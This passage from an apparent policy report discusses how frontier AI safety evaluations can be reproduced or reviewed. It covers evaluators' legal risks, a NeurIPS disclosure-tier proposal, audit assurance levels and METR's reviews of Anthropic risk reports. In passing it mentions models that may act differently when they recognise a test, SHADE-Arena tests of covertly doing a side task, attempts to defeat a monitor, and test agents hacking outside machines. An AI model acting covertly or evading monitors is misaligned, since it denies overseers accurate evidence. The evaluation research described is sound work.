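California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

Two other California bills concern who checks AI models. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private organisations to certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. Better auditors would help, but licensing or registering them wouldn't keep an old checkpoint available.

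Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but an audit may not include rerunning the tests. An auditor can often confirm from a company's records that it ran the tests it promised, even if the company has since deleted the model. Without the model, however, a second team couldn't rerun the tests to check the score.

The FRONTIER Act is only a bill in Congress, so it places no duties on developers. The White House Accord encourages outside audits but is voluntary.

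The table compares the EU, New York and California rules. Under both EU rules listed, outsiders can test a model, but the developer may later delete it.

| | Binding? | Outside testing | Keep the tested model? | Keep records? | Repeatable tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 and its implementing rules | Yes | If the Commission demands it | No | Covered elsewhere in the Act | No specific duty |
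| EU Code of Practice | Only as a commitment by signatories | Yes, with exceptions | No | Description of tests, ten years | Yes |
| RAISE Act and SB 53 | Yes | Not required, but large developers must report how far they used it | No | Unredacted versions of published information, five years | No |

The simplest reform would be for any law that requires an outside evaluation to also require the developer to keep the tested checkpoint, harness and settings for a fixed period after the report. The main burden would be guarding any helpful-only models.

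### What evaluators themselves risk

A second team can get into legal trouble for running the same test the developer ran. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid trying to bypass safeguards. A researcher who does this through an ordinary account could lose the account or be sued for breach of contract.

Computer-misuse law is a more serious worry. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that people who are entitled to access information don't break this law merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing under the Act, and a test of whether a model can answer biology questions may not count as security research.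 Britain's Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990 without a specific defence for good-faith security researchers.

Agents can also break into a stranger's computer during a test, as some did in Irregular's test environments. Hacking offences generally require intent, so a team that thought its machines were offline would have a good defence to a criminal charge. The victim might still sue for negligence.

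US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in the US. Restricted transcripts could fall outside the exemption for openly shared research, as the bird-flu papers did, so a British grader might need a licence to read one. Sending weights abroad could be harder still. A US rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government said that May that it would rescind the rule.

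Holding a hazardous transcript can also be legally risky. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Parliament added in 2019 that academic research and journalism can count as reasonable excuses. A grader at a private testing company would probably have a reasonable excuse too, but the Act doesn't mention commercial evaluation. If the transcript leaked and someone used it to harm people, the victims could also sue the grader's employer.

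Employees who help evaluators have only partial protection. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities, or to managers with the power to act. It doesn't list outside evaluators among those recipients, so it may not protect someone in the position the dismissed OpenAI researchers say they were in.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from punishment if they follow certain rules. In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed two kinds for AI testing. In a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow agreed disclosure rules. In a technical one, they would promise not to close those researchers' accounts. Longpre's group suggested that independent institutions could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

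The European Commission's Code contains a version of both. Signatories promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety, or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for evaluators than the OpenAI contracts for pre-release testing, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything.

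The company can insist on a longer delay in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk. The Code sets no maximum length for this delay. An open-ended delay makes sense for a working answer to a biology question, but the company shouldn't be able to use it to hide the overall score.

The public-safety condition could also cause arguments, because a dangerous-capability test checks whether the model will produce something dangerous. A properly contained test should satisfy the condition, but the two sides would be wise to agree on the containment in writing before the test.

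A company's promise can't protect an evaluator from people who haven't signed the Code, such as prosecutors, export officials or the owner of a hacked computer. Only legislation could deal with most of those risks. A law could protect teams that register their test plan, use an approved site and show hazardous transcripts only to cleared graders. It could also let officials decide on export licences before the test starts, and it should withdraw protection from a team that ignores the rules.

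## What can be claimed publicly when the evidence stays restricted?

Even when a contract or law lets outsiders test a model, the public usually gets only a summary of their findings. The value of that summary depends on whether the outsiders reran the test, read the restricted evidence, or only repeated what the developer told them. Several proposals would require reports to state which of these happened. METR's reviews of unredacted company reports give some idea of what reviewers with confidential access can tell the public.

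### The most important claims are often the hardest to check

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* is a May 2026 proposal by Varad Vishwarupe and three colleagues at the University of Oxford. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible, which they call an "evidential inversion". Researchers who report a score on a standard image-recognition test normally publish the code, weights and test set, although little depends on the result. A developer that reports that its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons may publish a few paragraphs and no protocol, even when that result is part of its reason for releasing the model.

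The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly loose. The group used its own judgment to rate how reproducible each kind of claim is. It also cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which companies averaged 40 out of 100, but that index measures general openness, not whether anyone could repeat a safety test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the inversion as a failure of scientific method. Better rules could narrow the gap but not close it, because the most important tests also tend to produce the most hazardous text.

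### Three tiers and a panel

The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS that claim a leading model is safe enough, below a threshold, or adequately protected. Each paper would include an inventory that lists, for every such claim, the evidence needed to check it, the main uncertainties, and one of three disclosure tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the researchers share | What the claim can support |
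|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication wouldn't materially increase the risk of harm | Prompts, code, grading rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but a confidential panel can read the evidence | The evidence to the panel, and a summary with reasons for the redactions to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
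| Restricted | Even a confidential panel can't see the evidence | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

The restricted tier would change current practice the most. A company could still mention a secret test, but it couldn't use the test to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. The same limit applies to claims that a model has crossed a threshold, which seems too strict. A false warning can do harm, but a false reassurance about biological weapons could do much more, so it would make sense to demand less evidence for warnings.

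Each inventory would also contain a scope statement that identifies the checkpoint, the test setting (offline or live product), the tools and filters in use, and anything that could make the result misleading. A claim without a proper scope statement would count as limited, whatever its tier.

A panel of five to seven people, serving three-year terms, would read the evidence in the controlled tier. Academic members couldn't have received money from a leading AI company in the previous two years. Members would have to step aside if they had recently written a paper with one of the researchers, owned a significant stake in the company or had close family working there. They would read the files on a secure system that logs every access, and they couldn't keep copies. Afterwards they would publish an "adequacy statement" of 200 to 500 words, giving their caveats without revealing the evidence.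 They could also move a claim to the public tier if they thought the evidence wasn't sensitive.

NeurIPS has no secure system of its own, so the files would go to a network of hosts, such as national AI institutes, METR and university laboratories. The conference's senior programme committee would match each paper to a host by subject, so researchers could not choose the most lenient one. The network could also keep running if one government closed its institute.

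Some of the details conflict. The main text limits the panel to academics and staff of national institutes, but an appendix also allows researchers from evaluators such as METR. In one appendix, the NeurIPS panel writes the adequacy statement, while in another, the host's reviewers write it and the panel checks their work. For a biology test, this choice would determine who reads the dangerous answers.

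Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with the inventory and a five-question checklist in the first year, then try out the panel on at most five papers in the second. In the third year, papers would start to carry one of three labels: "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim". The proposal comes from outside researchers and binds nobody unless NeurIPS adopts it.

### An invented test with 2,400 prompts

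The proposal illustrates the controlled tier with a fictional paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's main claim, based on 2,400 private prompts, is that the model stays below a threshold for "medium" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper also makes a public claim about how often the model refuses a published set of harmful prompts. It mentions 90 days of monitoring without a rise in incidents only as background, because that evidence is in the restricted tier.

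The panel receives the prompts, the grading rules, the reasons for the threshold, the score for each prompt, the checkpoint's hash and instructions for using the model. It finds the main claim adequately supported within the stated scope, with three caveats:

- The AI judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and the researchers didn't allow for this when they compared the result with the threshold.
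- They used only simple prompts, without the software that lets a model work as an agent.
- They didn't check whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

The fictional public summary calls these gaps "minor", which understates them. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate throughout, it would have misjudged about 192 of the 2,400 answers. If every mistake was a dangerous answer marked as harmless, the true rate of dangerous answers would be eight percentage points higher than the reported one. The sample statements omit the score and the threshold, so a reader can't tell whether eight points would matter. Simple prompting is also a weak way to find the limit of a model's ability, so the panel's conclusion could be correct and a government could still learn little from it about what a determined attacker could do.

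The example has another problem that its panel doesn't mention. The fictional paper's title credits refusal training with reducing the danger, but according to the scope statement, the researchers tested a version with relaxed refusals and no other safeguards. Such a test can suggest that the model lacks an ability, but not that refusal training reduced the danger. Readers can spot this problem from the scope statement, which is a good argument for requiring one.

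### Would companies and reviewers take part?

A company that disliked these rules could publish its results elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks. They add that a company's inability to meet even the controlled tier is evidence about its claim.

This may be true of research papers, but companies usually justify their release decisions in system cards, which conferences don't control. The labels would probably have more effect if regulators and large customers asked for them on system cards too.

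A small panel could also leak the evidence or become too friendly with the industry. Fixed terms, access logs and conflict-of-interest rules should help with both. But according to the proposal itself, there are few qualified reviewers, and some have ties to the companies whose work they would judge.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. Each paper would take the panel 40 to 60 hours, or roughly six to twelve hours per member, which is manageable for five papers. But the academic members would come from machine learning, AI safety or measurement theory, and people in those fields can't normally tell whether a virology protocol would work. The panel would therefore need biologists from a national institute or the host, or industry researchers, who could advise but not vote. Claims about weapons, hacking or deception wouldn't be eligible for a quicker review by a single reviewer.

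The proposal would also hide the researchers' identities from the panel. That seems unrealistic for a leading closed model, since the instructions for using it would probably reveal which company made it.

### Has the panel reproduced anything?

The controlled tier doesn't require anyone to run the model again. In six to twelve hours, a panel member could study the method and read a sample of transcripts. This review might reveal a lenient grading rule, but probably not the server faults or selective reporting that a rerun can expose.

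The panel's work is therefore a review, with some reanalysis if its members rescore answers. The label "Confidentially Reviewed" is accurate, but the word "reproducibility" in the proposal's title implies more than the panel does.

For a set of written questions, the host could go further without using many resources. If each of the 2,400 answers were 1,000 tokens long, a full rerun would produce 2.4 million tokens, slightly less than UK AISI allows for a single task in its time-horizon tests. The host could run the prompts on the checkpoint and have cleared graders score a sample. The paper could then carry a fourth label, "Confidentially Reproduced". A long cyber test would take far more resources to repeat, so a conference may only be able to expect a review.

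### What a report should contain

A label is more useful if the report also explains how the developer ran the test. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets out 28 criteria. They cover the threat, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's results, human baselines and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Twenty-three experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts, and five people tried a late version on two real reports to see whether their scores agreed.

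Some of the criteria would make a weak claim easy to spot. For full marks, a report has to state which scores would suggest that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scored lower would probably lack expert troubleshooting skills, while a higher score would only mean that the developer had to investigate further. Reports should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before release. All this has to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search other papers for it.

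Under the STREAM standard, developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. STREAM also asks for an example question and answer, in which the developer can replace dangerous passages with labels. In the standard's illustration, some labels give the number of missing steps and their approximate length, so a reader can see how demanding the question was without learning the answer.

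This is a sensible compromise, but its usefulness depends largely on what the independent party writes. "We have received the missing details" confirms only that the details exist. "We have read them, and the report describes them accurately" is much more useful, but neither statement means that anyone reran the test.

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting. A developer could get full marks for a clear description of a badly designed test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They also point out that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test.

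OpenAI recommends a similar list of details in its playbook for outside evaluators. It also says evaluators should call a result a lower bound on the model's ability if performance is still improving at the largest budget tested.

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. Miles Brundage works at the auditing institute AVERI, and several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

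| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors do | Could they catch deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Run their own tests through an API and read selected documents | No, they mostly take the company's word |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Also rerun a sample of the company's tests and interview staff | They could catch cherry-picking but not sophisticated fraud |
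| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Also follow training and releases continuously, with full access to the models | Most of it |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also check the hardware and make unannounced inspections | Nearly all of it |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take until at least 2027. They recommended AAL-2, the lowest level at which auditors reproduce any of the developer's tests, as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

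They also give an example of what an auditor could conclude at each level. The AAL-1 example is suitably modest. The auditors report that they found no evidence of a particular hacking ability in a three-week evaluation through an API. In the AAL-2 example, the auditors say they "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", although the method requires them to rerun only a sample. Most readers would assume that the auditors had repeated all the tests.

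The more tests auditors rerun, the more likely they are to include one that the company misreported. Suppose a company ran 40 tests and misreported four of them. If the auditors reran five tests chosen at random, they would have a 43% chance of including at least one of the four. With ten tests, the chance would be 70%. An audit report should therefore say how many tests the auditors reran, out of how many, and who chose them.

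Brundage and colleagues say that at the highest levels, auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially.

### What METR could say about the redactions

Anthropic has let METR read full versions of some of its risk reports since 2025. These reviews have mainly concerned whether a model might sabotage people's work or automate research, not whether it could help someone build a weapon, but reviewers could comment on redactions to a biology report in much the same way.

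For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the public and unredacted versions of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It asked METR four questions about the redactions:

- What kind of information was missing?
- Were the reasons Anthropic gave publicly for removing it sound?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
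- Did any of the missing information affect METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions justified on balance. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be more confident that the rest of the text was complete. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned the computing power used to train Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR asked Anthropic to summarise that information publicly, and the final report included more about it.

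METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is more specific. Anthropic's report, on Claude Opus 4.6, had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and the fifth to public safety. METR said that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it thought the public safety label should also mention operational security. METR also said that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. Readers can learn from these comments what kind of information was redacted and that it had little influence on METR's conclusions, without seeing the information itself.

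Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly complete a suspicious side task during normal work. In private correspondence, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported, neither of which was apparent from the published score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

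METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a mistake in how Anthropic had summarised its evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic wrote that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested otherwise, and the company had followed up with them. METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question, and that the other 15 employees had said only that the chance of the model meeting the threshold was below 50%, the lowest option available.

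METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use. A headline saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true but misleading. METR (2026) published its original review alongside a version that allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections, and recommended the original.

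Rerunning a capability test wouldn't have uncovered the survey mistake, because the mistake was in the summary. Confidential review and reproduction can therefore each catch errors the other would miss.

Anthropic could veto both 2026 reviews, but it let METR say publicly that they were under way, so people might have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants to limit the company's power to redactions in future. It seems to have got closer to that with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* relays METR's statement that the companies could approve which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR states near the top of the report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Apollo later secured a similar right to explain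 how redactions affect its findings at OpenAI.

Evidence about chemical and biological weapons would need reviewers other than METR, which didn't review those sections of the February report and said it lacked the relevant expertise. Someone also has to arrange an outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report and said it should at least do so next time.

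### The Claude Mythos Preview documents

A developer can publish a great deal without making its results reproducible. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic released a system card for Claude Mythos Preview that is 244 pages long, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it. The same day, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which discusses the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

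Both documents include a list of later corrections. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the system card because it came from a different model. Two days after that, it clarified in the risk update that its attempts to defeat a monitoring system had covered only one key component. That correction narrows a safety claim, and Anthropic deserves credit for listing it openly. Because such corrections can change a published claim, anyone who cites one of these documents should record the version.

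Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview as an example because they consider it the most cooperative case of disclosure so far. UK AISI had tested the model on its own cyber ranges, and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre had published a separate assessment. But Vishwarupe's group says key sections of the risk report were redacted, the capability tests relied heavily on Anthropic's own methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims. UK AISI's results are strong independent evidence about the model's hacking ability, but they don't show whether Anthropic's biology scores were correct.

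Readers can't always tell how much a redaction hides. One entry in the contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report reads only "Appendix redacted". A reviewer with the full text could at least say what the appendix was about and whether it affected the conclusions.

The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic's launch partners had access to the model well before 7 April, so the company's own policy required it to publish the risk discussion earlier. If that is right, some people outside Anthropic were using the model before the public could read any of this evidence.

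### Telling the claims apart

A reader can usually classify a safety claim by finding out who ran the model and who read its answers.

| Status | Wording that would justify it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | "A second team reran all 200 tasks on the same checkpoint, confirmed by its hash. Its score was within the margin we had agreed beforehand." | Both teams may have used a poor test or weak elicitation |
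| Reviewed in confidence | "Two outside experts read the full report and 100 transcripts that they chose. They did not run the model." | A rerun might give a different score |
| Asserted | "We tested the model and found that it was below our threshold." | Almost anything, including the grading |

People use words such as "validated" and "confirmed" for all three, so those words don't show which one is meant. "Independently tested" is also ambiguous, because it may describe a replication with new tasks.

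A developer might write that "external experts validated our finding that the model is below the biology threshold". A more honest version might be: "Two biologists read 220 of the 1,000 transcripts and agreed with our grades on 205. They did not run the model. We could remove hazardous details from their report, but we could not change their conclusions." This version would not help an attacker, and readers could see from it that the experts reviewed the result without reproducing it. If a developer won't provide this much detail, readers should treat the claim as an unsupported assertion.
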